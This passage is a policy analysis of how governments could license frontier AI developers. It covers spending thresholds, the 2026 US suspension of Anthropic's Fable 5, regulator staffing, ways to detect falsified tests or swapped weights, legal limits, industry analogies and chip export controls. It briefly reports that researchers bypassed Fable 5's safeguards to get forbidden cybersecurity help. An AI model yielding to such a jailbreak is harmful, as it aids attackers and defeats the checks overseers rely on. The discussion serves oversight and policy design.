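Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the law cover large developers, whichever models they build. The threshold might be a company's total yearly spending on AI research, or on compute. Once a company crossed it, its duties could extend to everything it does with AI. This avoids most of the problems with counting operations, because the company is responsible for a new ability whether it comes from pretraining, reinforcement learning or a team of agents. If one of its models designs a far more efficient successor, the successor is covered too. The rules can also cover conduct not tied to a particular model, such as how the company guards its research secrets or watches for sabotage by insiders.

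Revenue is the easiest number to audit, but it is a poor measure of how advanced a company's research is. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a June discussion draft that covered companies that had trained a frontier model and had at least $500 million in annual revenue. That would include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A laboratory that had raised $5 billion from investors and sold nothing would be exempt, even if it was closer to AGI than any of them. A spending test would cover it, and the FRONTIER Act, which the same sponsors introduced in July, uses both spending and revenue in its tiers.

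Spending tests also misclassify some projects. A carmaker could spend $1 billion on driving software that has no prospect of becoming AGI. The June draft's second condition, having trained a frontier model, would exempt the carmaker, but regulators would again need a definition of a frontier model. A company might also move its research into an affiliate to stay under the limit, so the law would have to count related firms' spending together. Tax authorities and bank regulators already deal with such problems, which seem easier to manage than deciding what counts as a training operation. For the companies now at the frontier, spending is probably the best of the substitutes.

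### The small team with a new method

A spending test deliberately exempts small teams, so it would not cover a powerful model trained by one. Suppose that in three years 12 people train a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP today, using the 200 chips in the faster of the two estimates. They would have spent a few million dollars, and their run would be 1/185 the size of the American threshold and 1/18 the size of the European one. It would also fall below 10^24 FLOP, the level above which MIRI's treaty would ban new runs, though the treaty would still require permission for it.

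Only a capability threshold would classify this model correctly, and it would work only if somebody tested the model. The team might not realise what it had built, or might prefer not to find out. To be reasonably sure that the model was tested, a government would have to require tests from everyone who trains a model above some very low level of compute. MIRI's lower limit of 10^22 FLOP would be low enough, but it would also cover university groups and start-ups with no interest in AGI. They would all have to register their training runs and pay for testing, which the smallest would find hardest to afford. A short automated test would cost them less but would be easier to pass, accidentally or deliberately.

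Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on how likely such a team is. If the most valuable methods bring large gains only in large runs, as Davidson suggests many do, a small team would struggle to discover them. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a method improves efficiency by 10% in a run of 10^20 FLOP and fourfold in one of 10^25. A team that could afford only the smaller run might reasonably discard it. But a small team could instead use a method that a large company has published or leaked, or train its model on the outputs of a stronger one.

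For now, the burden of testing every developer looks too great for a danger that nobody has yet demonstrated. A government could instead wait until small developers release notable new models, then test those models itself. This would place no burden on the developers and would show whether small teams were catching up, but it would miss any model that a team didn't release.

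## Whether a government could run the procedures, and at what cost

In June 2026 the US government began deciding when the public could use new frontier models, although Congress had passed no licensing law and officials had published no standard. This is the best evidence so far of how government approval might work, though the process was improvised.

### The American approvals of 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed the order described in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their ability to attack computers. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing a covered model with "trusted partners", the outside organisations that get it early. An earlier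 draft proposed 90 days, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The order made all of this voluntary and gave officials 60 days to design the details.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 a week later, along with Mythos 5, a more restricted counterpart. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on 12 June, ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

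Accounts of the reason differ. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* cites reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform forbidden cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the flaws, which other public models could also do. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. An anonymous White House official said export controls had been "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate.

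On 26 June the department let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The department lifted its controls on Anthropic on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations. OpenAI got approval for a broad launch on 8 July.

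Officials reportedly finished the testing framework in early August but declined to publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). It was still unpublished on 13 October, and outsiders didn't know which models it covered or who could read it (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

### A power to block without published criteria

The government can evidently take a model off the market within hours. But export controls do only part of what an approval system would have to do, because they restrict foreigners. American customers lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign ones, so a developer that had verified nationality could have kept serving them. As Anthropic described the order, it also left the company's American employees free to use Mythos 5 internally or train its successor.

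The legal basis was uncertain too. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the unpublished letter invoked rules on military and intelligence uses, and that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules. These controls normally target a defined use, such as developing a weapon, and the Atlantic Council considers them a poor fit for suspending a whole service. Just Security argued in June that courts would immediately stop a mandatory permit scheme with no plausible basis in statute. No court tested that prediction over the June order, because Anthropic complied and negotiated. OpenAI had formally volunteered, so it would have had even less to challenge.

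On 18 June four House members from both parties requested the criteria and evidence behind the export controls (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026)). In August five senators asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) from a capability that creates unacceptable risk, and how a company could appeal (Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026)).

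The distinction matters because Anthropic thinks no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, officials could recall every frontier model. Anthropic has a stake in this claim, but researchers have repeatedly got around other companies' safeguards too. The terms on which the department lifted the controls don't help the next applicant much, because they don't include a test that a model can pass or fail. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate on future models and report malicious activity.

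Some secrecy is defensible, because developers could train for a published cyberattack benchmark and a published jailbreak would help attackers. But the government could still publish its deadlines, the kinds of risk it considers and a way to appeal. Without these, nobody can tell whether a decision was made for security or political reasons. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and the two were in court over the label. Anthropic still supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, provided that a statute makes the process transparent and fair.

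### Staff, money and time

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, is the obvious choice to run such a process. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding this year at about $15 million. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has close to $90 million and more than three times the staff.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for a minimal version of its present duties and $84 million to carry out all of them. It puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and $84 million for 240, if CAISI spent nothing on computing or anything else. These estimates cover testing, standards and advice. A licensing agency would also need lawyers, inspectors and people to hear appeals.

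The administration has asked for $28 million for next year (NIST (2026)). The June discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, but the Act authorised no money for the new office that would run it. $100 million is about what one leading model cost to train in 2024, so the government could easily afford a competent agency.

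Getting officials to use one may be harder. CAISI seems to have tested Fable 5 days before the shutdown, but Transformer reports that the results had little influence on the decision, which the president's advisers fought over. In April the White House had removed CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, which prompted a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026). Neither CAISI nor AISI can force a company to do anything, but AISI appears to get more done. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety reports on the models involved in June list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

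Private assessors could do some of the work. Nobody can give a reliable number of qualified ones, because Congress hasn't passed any of the bills that would license them, but the number needed is easier to estimate. Suppose each review takes ten specialists six weeks, or 60 person-weeks, and each specialist works 46 weeks a year. Twenty reviews a year would then need

20 × 60 / 46 ≈ **26 specialists**

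The median forecast is that 81 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. Regulators would need about 106 people to review that many in one year, and more if major updates needed their own reviews. That is a small staff for a government, but the same people can earn far more at the companies they would be checking.

Time is a tighter constraint. Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April and had launched Mythos 5 by the second week of June.

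| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| From Anthropic's first Mythos model to Mythos 5 | About 2 months |
| GPT-5.6, from limited release to government go-ahead | 12 days |
| Early access under the June order | Up to 30 days |
| Early access as first proposed | 90 days |
| Making a new federal rule, after drafting | 7 to 12 months |
| US target for a standard drug review | 10 months after filing |
| US safety review of NuScale's small reactor | About 3½ years |

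A 30-day review would take up half the interval between those two models, and the 90 days first proposed would have been longer than the whole interval. The public may also wait more than 30 days, because under the order trusted partners get the model after the review and before the public does.

The figure for rules comes from *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), which lists the steps an American agency must normally take. The White House budget office reviews the draft for up to 90 days, the public has 30 to 180 days to comment, and the budget office then has up to 90 days to review the final version. A test standard could be several model generations old by the time it took effect. Congress could exempt the agency from some of these steps, and courts sometimes allow an agency to skip public comment for "good cause", as they did after the September 11 attacks for rules to keep people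 considered security risks from getting pilots' licences. Skipping steps would save months, but public comment lets outsiders point out a bad test before anyone relies on it.

### Catching a developer that breaks the rules

A regulator with enough staff would still have to find out whether developers were telling the truth. The simplest way to detect false test data is to repeat some of the tests. Suppose Alder's developer submits 500 results and has falsified 5% of them. If the regulator reruns 59, chosen at random, the chance of picking at least one false result is about

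1 − 0.95^59 ≈ **95%**

But if the developer falsified only the one result that mattered, the chance of catching it is 59 in 500, or about 12%. So inspectors should always repeat the most important tests and choose the rest at random. They also can't tell from repeating tests whether a developer ran an experiment ten times and submitted only the best result. Detecting this requires a log of every run, preferably copied in real time to a computer the developer can't alter.

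A developer might also change the model after approval. The regulator can record a hash of the approved weights, a short code computed from the file. Changing even one number in the file changes the hash. A matching hash proves that a stored file is the approved one, but not that the company's servers are running it. Inspectors could ask the stored copy and the public service the same questions and compare the answers. A big difference would justify an investigation, though new instructions or tools could also change the answers, and the comparison might miss a small change aimed at a single ability.

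Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and reduced pollution while it lasted. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the fraud by measuring exhaust on the road. To guard against similar cheating, an AI regulator could buy access under another name and test what ordinary customers get.

Undeclared internal deployment is harder to detect because no customer sees the model. Inspectors can compare the company's chips and electricity bills with its records of what the chips ran, which should reveal a large secret training run. At the speed assumed earlier for H100 chips, Alder's 3 × 10^26 FLOP would occupy 40,000 chips for 12 weeks, which even a company with 100,000 chips would find hard to explain. But a few dozen engineers using the finished model might need only 200 of those 100,000 chips, or 0.2%, which ordinary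 errors in the records could hide.

Employees are the most likely source of information about that kind of breach. They also know things that aren't in any log, such as why OpenAI's staff let the July cyberattack test continue after an alarm in June. But they can't report what they haven't noticed, such as the January break-in that Anthropic missed for months. They may keep quiet if they could lose their shares or careers by reporting, so legal protection matters as much as a hotline for reports.

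Companies' own reports give regulators some of the information they lack. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that a duty to report keeps regulators from missing dangers in models they have no access to. The duty works best for accidents, because a company that has deliberately broken the rules is unlikely to report itself unless it expects someone else to report it first.

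### What the US Constitution allows

Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law before an agency could license frontier models. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a question of major economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher have no doubt that licensing AI is such a question. Since a 2024 decision, courts have stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of their powers. Congress can leave the technical standards to experts, but it would have to state plainly that the agency may refuse to license a model.

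How courts would apply the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, is less predictable. In the 1990s a doctoral student, Daniel Bernstein, needed an export licence to publish an encryption program and sued when the State Department refused one. A district court held that source code, which people can read, is speech (Lawfare). An appeals court later distinguished it from object code, which only instructs a machine. Neither ruling binds other courts, but Mark and Scher infer that judges would probably protect training algorithms and not weights, because people don't communicate with each other in billions of numbers.

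Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues for First Amendment protection on different grounds: people have a right to receive information whatever its source, and a developer that chooses training data and sets a model's guardrails exercises editorial control, as a newspaper does. The legal scholar Peter Salib replies that AI output isn't protected speech, because no protected speaker is communicating, but that the tools people use to speak and listen get a weaker form of protection. The Supreme Court hasn't decided the question.

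If courts treated a model licence as a restraint on speech, the government would have to justify each refusal promptly, which conflicts with leaving the burden of proof on the applicant. As a compromise, a statute could require the developer to submit evidence and the agency, if it refuses, to explain by a fixed date why the evidence falls short.

Courts might not insist on this if the tests concerned what a model does rather than what it expresses, which is the defense in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. Even under the strictest review, the government can sometimes win. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, including in peaceful dispute resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think help with biological weapons would fit that precedent, but some judges may find loss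 of control too abstract. Procedures aimed at loss of control, the danger that most worries their supporters, could therefore be the hardest to defend in court.

Restrictions on research would face a higher legal barrier. To stop a publication in advance, the American government must show that it would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a federal judge agreed that the government had shown this and barred a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. MIRI's proposed ban on research into more capable AI would have to pass the same test, and the government would have much less physical evidence of the danger than it had for the bomb.

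Even disclosure rules may end up in court. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe California as an early test case. All of these forecasts are tentative, and MIRI calls Mark and Scher's paper a starting point for future work on its page for the paper. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, sensibly recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing law without waiting to learn whether model weights count as speech.

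### The record in drugs, nuclear power and aviation

Mark and Scher suggest the American regulators of drugs, reactors and aircraft as models for regulating AI. All three have decades of results, but it is hard to separate the effect of approval from everything else that changed.

Since 1962, American drug companies have had to prove that new medicines are effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half, and he blamed the law. Critics replied that the decline had begun earlier and had also happened abroad. Drug review can also prevent harm, as it did with thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. An American reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept it off the market, and the United States had only a handful of cases. Those occurred partly because the company seeking approval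 had already given the drug to over 1,000 doctors for trials, much as an AI developer might share an unapproved model with partners.

In 1992 Congress let the drug regulator charge fees and hire more reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines. Typical review times fell from about two years to about one. Tomas Philipson and colleagues later estimated that the faster reviews had saved well over 100,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had taken at most about 56,000. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Hiring more reviewers therefore seems to be the best remedy for delay, and setting deadlines without hiring more seems risky. This probably applies to AI as well. Drug trials are a weaker model for AI, because a pill stays the same after approval and mainly harms the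 people who take it.

Getting a nuclear reactor approved can be very expensive. NuScale, an American company, spent over $500 million and two million hours of labour preparing its application for a small reactor design. The cost of building American reactors also rose steeply from the late 1960s, and critics often blame changing safety rules. A 2020 MIT-led study attributed nearly three-quarters of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as engineering and supervision, which safety rules explain only in part. South Korea, which also licenses its reactors, kept costs down by building similar designs repeatedly.

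AI developers rarely build the same design twice, so the American experience with nuclear power is more relevant to them than the Korean one. But a new rule in the middle of a training run doesn't require physical reconstruction, as it can when a reactor is half built. Caution can also backfire. Utilities that gave up on reactors often burned coal instead, and coal smoke kills many more people than reactors do.

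Aviation has the best safety record of the three. According to Arnold Barnett of MIT, a passenger's risk of death worldwide fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Certification accounts for only part of that improvement. Better engines, better training and the careful investigation of every crash also contributed.

The 737 MAX shows how certification can fail. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long let Boeing employees carry out many of the checks on its behalf, because it lacked the staff and Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft. The MAX had software that could push the nose down when a single sensor reported too steep a climb. During development, Boeing increased how far the software could move the tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but the safety analysis it had sent the FAA still gave the lower figure. Two crashes, in October 2018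 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about the software.

Most of this carries over to AI. An understaffed agency would be tempted to delegate its checks to developers, and a model is easier to change after its assessment than an aircraft is. The SAFE AI Act draft partly avoids the delegation problem because the evaluators inside companies would work for the government, although they would still depend on the developer for much of their information. The way aviation regulators learn does not carry over. Aviation became safe partly because investigators could study each crash and correct later aircraft, and supporters of a halt doubt that anyone would get that chance after the first serious failure of an AGI.

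### What developers would pay

The best-known official estimate of compliance costs covers systems much smaller than frontier models. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the rules for a typical "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The system would cost about €170,000, so compliance would add roughly 5% to 9%. That percentage does not apply to a frontier model, because a safety plan costs about the same to write whether the training run costs $100 million or $1 billion.

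A rough calculation gives a better idea. Suppose a frontier developer needs 100 people for the tests, records and applications, and pays each of them three times the Institute for Progress's government figure. The annual cost is

100 × 3 × $350,000 = **$105 million**

This is about 1% of $10 billion, the spending that puts a company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier.

Delaying a release could cost a company more than the paperwork. If a new model would earn $1 billion in its first three months, a 30-day wait would postpone about $330 million of revenue. The company would recover much of that later, unless a rival released a better model in the meantime. Protecting model weights against the most capable foreign governments could also cost more than the paperwork, but a prudent company would pay for some of that security even without a mandate.

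A government could therefore reduce the burden on developers most by spending more itself. Another $70 million a year would bring CAISI to the Institute for Progress's full budget. If that money shortened reviews of ten such models by a week each, developers would receive about $770 million of revenue a week sooner.

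## Whether developers could escape the rules by working in another country

Mandatory procedures add costs and delays, which give a developer a reason to look for a country that doesn't require them. National rules could also fail if the most dangerous project belonged to a foreign company they never covered, or if someone abroad published a model's weights for anyone to download. Of these three cases, governments have the most power over a company that tries to leave and the least over weights that are already public.

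### What ties a developer to a country

According to Abiri, OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to countries with minimal oversight. Such a warning can influence legislators even if no developer moves, so it matters whether a developer could relocate.

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that an American developer probably couldn't escape the rules by moving abroad. The company would have to move its chips, staff, money and model weights, and the president can forbid this without Congress's approval. Shipping controlled chips abroad counts as an export even if the company keeps them, and an emergency powers law lets the president freeze assets and block transactions that involve foreigners. Smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, but a frontier developer would have to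 move millions, and it could hardly keep the plan secret from its own employees.

| Tie | Why it holds | What could loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centres in the US | New data centres abroad |
| Staff | Hundreds or thousands of people would have to agree to move | AI that does more of their work |
| Capital | Investors and major banks need access to the US | Foreign investors with no American business |
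| Power | A data centre needs a large supply where it stands | Cheaper electricity elsewhere |
| Customers | A weak tie, since a developer can sell online from anywhere | |
| Weights | The government could make it a crime to export them | They are very easy to copy |

The weights of Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, copying them would take

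1.56 × 10^12 × 8 / 10^10 ≈ 1,250 seconds, or **about 21 minutes**

But whoever received them would still need dozens of advanced chips to serve many customers, and far more to train a successor.

Redwood Research argues convincingly that a whole company would struggle to leave the United States against the president's wishes. The argument is weaker if the president dislikes the law the company wants to avoid. It also doesn't apply to most other countries. A British or French developer that moved to California would be closer to chips and investors, and its own government would have few ways to stop it.

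Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* predicts that as AI improves, companies will depend less on specialised staff and will choose locations that offer computing capacity, electricity and light regulation. Developers would then have less need to be in cities with many engineers, but they would depend even more on data centres, which are much easier for a government to control than people are.

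Strict rules don't always make a country unattractive. After the American government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June, Austria's digitalisation secretary, Alexander Pröll, proposed bringing the company to the EU, citing legal certainty as one attraction. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* calls the idea unrealistic, partly because President Trump would probably retaliate.

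### What companies have done so far

No frontier developer appears to have left a country because of an AI safety law. This is only weak evidence that they won't leave, because California's law is less than a year old and the EU could not fine these developers until August. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on regulating AI through data-centre companies, called for research into how far developers would go to avoid oversight.

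The evidence is better for products that companies withhold. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, mostly data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any, though the Act's duties for general-purpose models covered only the last ten months of the data, when nobody could yet enforce them. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any public releases.

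If a company withholds a model from Europe, Europeans get it late or never. The company's research stays where it was, so the company does not escape any rule that applies to training or internal use.

Some companies have moved their work because of other government restrictions. Butterfly Effect, the Beijing start-up behind the AI agent Manus, moved its operations to Singapore in 2025. A source told AFP that the company moved mainly because the United States was investigating one of its investors under rules that restrict investment in Chinese AI (Anews' *Caught between great powers* (2026)). Meta then agreed to buy the company for a reported $2 billion. China reportedly stopped two of the founders from leaving the country, and in April 2026 it ordered the companies to undo the deal. Meta and Manus were separating by August.

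China showed that a government can pull back a company that has already left. But The Straits Times' *What China's blocking of Manus deal means for its AI start-ups* says Chinese founders now face a choice between staying for good and starting abroad from the first day. If founders start abroad, their country can lose AI companies without any of them appearing to leave.

Alibaba and ByteDance moved their training abroad but kept their headquarters in China. By November 2025 both were training their newest models in rented data centres in Southeast Asia, where they could use Nvidia chips that they couldn't buy in China, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Finance.ua's *Китайские технологические гиганты переносят обучение ИИ-моделям за границу из-за санкций США*. The arrangement was legal at the time.

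Renting computers abroad is probably the easiest way to avoid a rule about training. A developer subject to a licensing law could train Alder, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, in Malaysia without moving any engineers. Legislators can prevent this by applying the law to the company and its affiliates wherever they train, though inspectors would need the host country's permission to visit the data centre.

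### Clinical trials and gene editing

Medical research has a longer record of moving across borders. The EU introduced stricter rules for clinical trials in 2004. In 2012 the European Commission reported that applications to run trials had fallen by 25% between 2007 and 2011, while the average wait to start one had risen by 90%, to 152 days. The Commission warned against blaming the fall on the rules alone. Seth Glickman and colleagues found in 2009 that the 20 largest American drug companies were running 157 of their 509 late-stage trials entirely outside the United States. Costs also matter a great deal, and they noted that a leading Indian hospital might charge a tenth as much per patient as an American one.

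Moving the work abroad did not free these companies from American law, because they still needed the US drug regulator's approval to sell a medicine in the United States. The regulator could reject foreign results that fell short of its standards, but it had trouble checking them. A government audit found that in 2008 the regulator inspected 1.9% of trial sites in the United States and only 0.7% of those abroad.

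Nobody has comparable counts for changes to human embryos, but a few cases are well documented. In 2016 the New York fertility doctor John Zhang announced the birth of a boy from an egg with a donor's mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy and carry some DNA. Like gene editing, this technique makes a genetic change that some children can pass on. Congress had barred the drug regulator from considering applications for it, so Zhang's team created the embryo in New York and implanted it in Mexico. The regulator objected in 2017, after the birth.

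China's official guidelines already prohibited producing gene-edited babies, but they did not stop the scientist He Jiankui from producing the first ones there, without going abroad. A court later found that his team had forged its ethics approval, and he went to prison for three years.

The drug companies needed a regulator's approval later, whereas Zhang and He had what they wanted once the babies were born. A developer that plans to sell AGI in many countries would, like the drug companies, still need regulators' approval. One that wants AGI for its own research or for an army is more like Zhang and He, because it may not need anyone's approval once the system is built.

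### How far the EU can reach through its market

The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies much as American drug law does. Any provider that places a general-purpose model on the European market has to follow the Act, wherever its offices and computers are. To stop companies from evading the rules, the Act also covers AI systems run from outside the EU if their output is intended for use in the EU, according to a passage quoted in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025). Otherwise a European firm could send its data to a contractor in Singapore, have an unregulated system analyse it, and bring back the answers.

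A company with many European customers would lose more money by leaving the EU than by complying. A developer with an annual turnover of €10 billion, a fifth of it in the EU, would lose €2 billion in turnover a year by leaving. Safety staff and paperwork would cost about $105 million, according to the rough estimate in the previous section, and even the maximum European fine would be €300 million. The Commission can also make a provider withdraw its model, so a developer couldn't safely pay the fine and carry on.

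Kyrychenko and colleagues point out that the obligations can extend well beyond Europe. A developer that signs the Code of Practice must respect its limits on collecting copyrighted material everywhere, including on websites in Ukraine. A safety rule could work the same way, since a company that tests a model for European customers has little reason to train a second, less tested version for everyone else.

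None of this applies if the developer sells nothing in Europe. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and it doesn't cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If a laboratory in Singapore built Alder, used it only to design Alder's successor and had no European customers, the EU couldn't fine the laboratory and would have no sales to block. Control over market access therefore gives the EU the least influence over the project that supporters of a mandate fear most, a secret attempt to build AGI for power instead of revenue.

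A project outside European and American law may still have to obey another country's laws. Abiri says the idea that Chinese AI development is an unregulated "wild west" is largely a myth. But a foreign government could enforce its rules loosely, or run the project itself.

### How far chips extend a country's power

Even a foreign project with no need for customers would need chips. American companies design the best ones, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the machines for making them come from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. The United States has used this position since 2022 to restrict what China can buy. In principle, it could refuse chips to developers in any country who would not follow a set of safety procedures.

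But the country that controls the chips has to be willing to withhold them, and the United States has repeatedly changed its position. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, and began considering them case by case. It capped shipments at half of the chip's American sales, which would still allow nearly 900,000 chips or their equivalent, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce that year (Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). Based on the earlier figures for the similar H100, that many chips working together could complete Alder's training run in under four days.

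David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defended the policy by arguing that keeping Chinese AI dependent on American chips preserves American leverage. China seemed to see that dependence as a danger. It told its companies to pause their orders, and later approved some purchases while reportedly requiring the companies to buy domestic chips as well. By March both governments were restricting the trade.

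The January rule also shows how hard it would be to attach safety conditions to chip sales. Exporters must certify that their Chinese customers have checks to keep the chips from the army. Khawam cites analysts at the Center for a New American Security who doubt that anyone could verify this, since a buyer can redirect chips once they are in China. It would be even harder to verify that a buyer had tested a model properly before using it.

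Smuggling weakens the controls further. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*). He blamed buyers far down the supply chain and denied that Nvidia had broken export law.

Much of the Senate's questioning of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang was about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspectors could not check some shipments. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026)). Nvidia's general counsel had testified to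 two House committees the day before. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs one of them, said afterwards that Nvidia had probably had controls suited to a maker of video game chips (KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026)).

The government was slow too. The Commerce Department had opened its own investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, but in November 2026 the Treasury Secretary complained that the department was late to restrict exports to the company. Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Officials who enforce a safety rule through chip exports will often face the same pressure, because presidents also want trade deals with the countries worth pressing.

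Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips instead of smuggling them. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. It also cites Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, who says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American law bars from export to China. If he is right, the companies could have either smuggled the chips or rented them.

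On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to close this route. Chip exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that will offer companies with Chinese parents more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 750 H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such companies must obtain a licence within 90 days or face restrictions on future exports (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)). On the figures used earlier, 16 of these chips perform 10^22 operations in a week, so 750 would perform

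750 / 16 × 10^22 ≈ **4.7 × 10^23 FLOP a week**

A company that stayed just under the limit would need about four years to reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations, but only 21 weeks to reach the European threshold of 10^25. If the rule can be enforced, it should stop Chinese companies from renting enough chips in one place for the largest runs, but it would not stop a smaller run that used better methods.

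Chip controls seem to have slowed Chinese developers. In January Alibaba's leading AI scientist put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in AI within five years at 20% at most, and gave the shortage of computing power as the main reason. But having fewer chips doesn't necessarily make a developer more careful. Export controls give a country with safety procedures more time, and they spread those procedures only if that country offers chips to those who adopt them.

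### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, governments cannot recall them by restricting market access or controlling chips. How much this undermines a national rule depends on how far the best downloadable models are behind the most capable models.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked for the date when a commercial model first matched each open one on a general index of capability. *Open-weight models* collects Epoch AI's estimates of the gap between open and commercial models. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute, and Tom's Hardware reports one by Mozilla, which campaigns for open models.

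| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best Chinese open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, August 2026 | Cyberattack ability | 4–7 months |
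| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattack ability | 6–7 months |

All of these estimates compare public models, but leading developers have stronger ones that they haven't released, so the gap between open models and the most capable ones is wider than estimated. Hardware limits put ordinary users further behind. Mozilla's suggested setup for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 specialised chips, and the best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the best one overall. A criminal gang with money could still rent the chips it needed.

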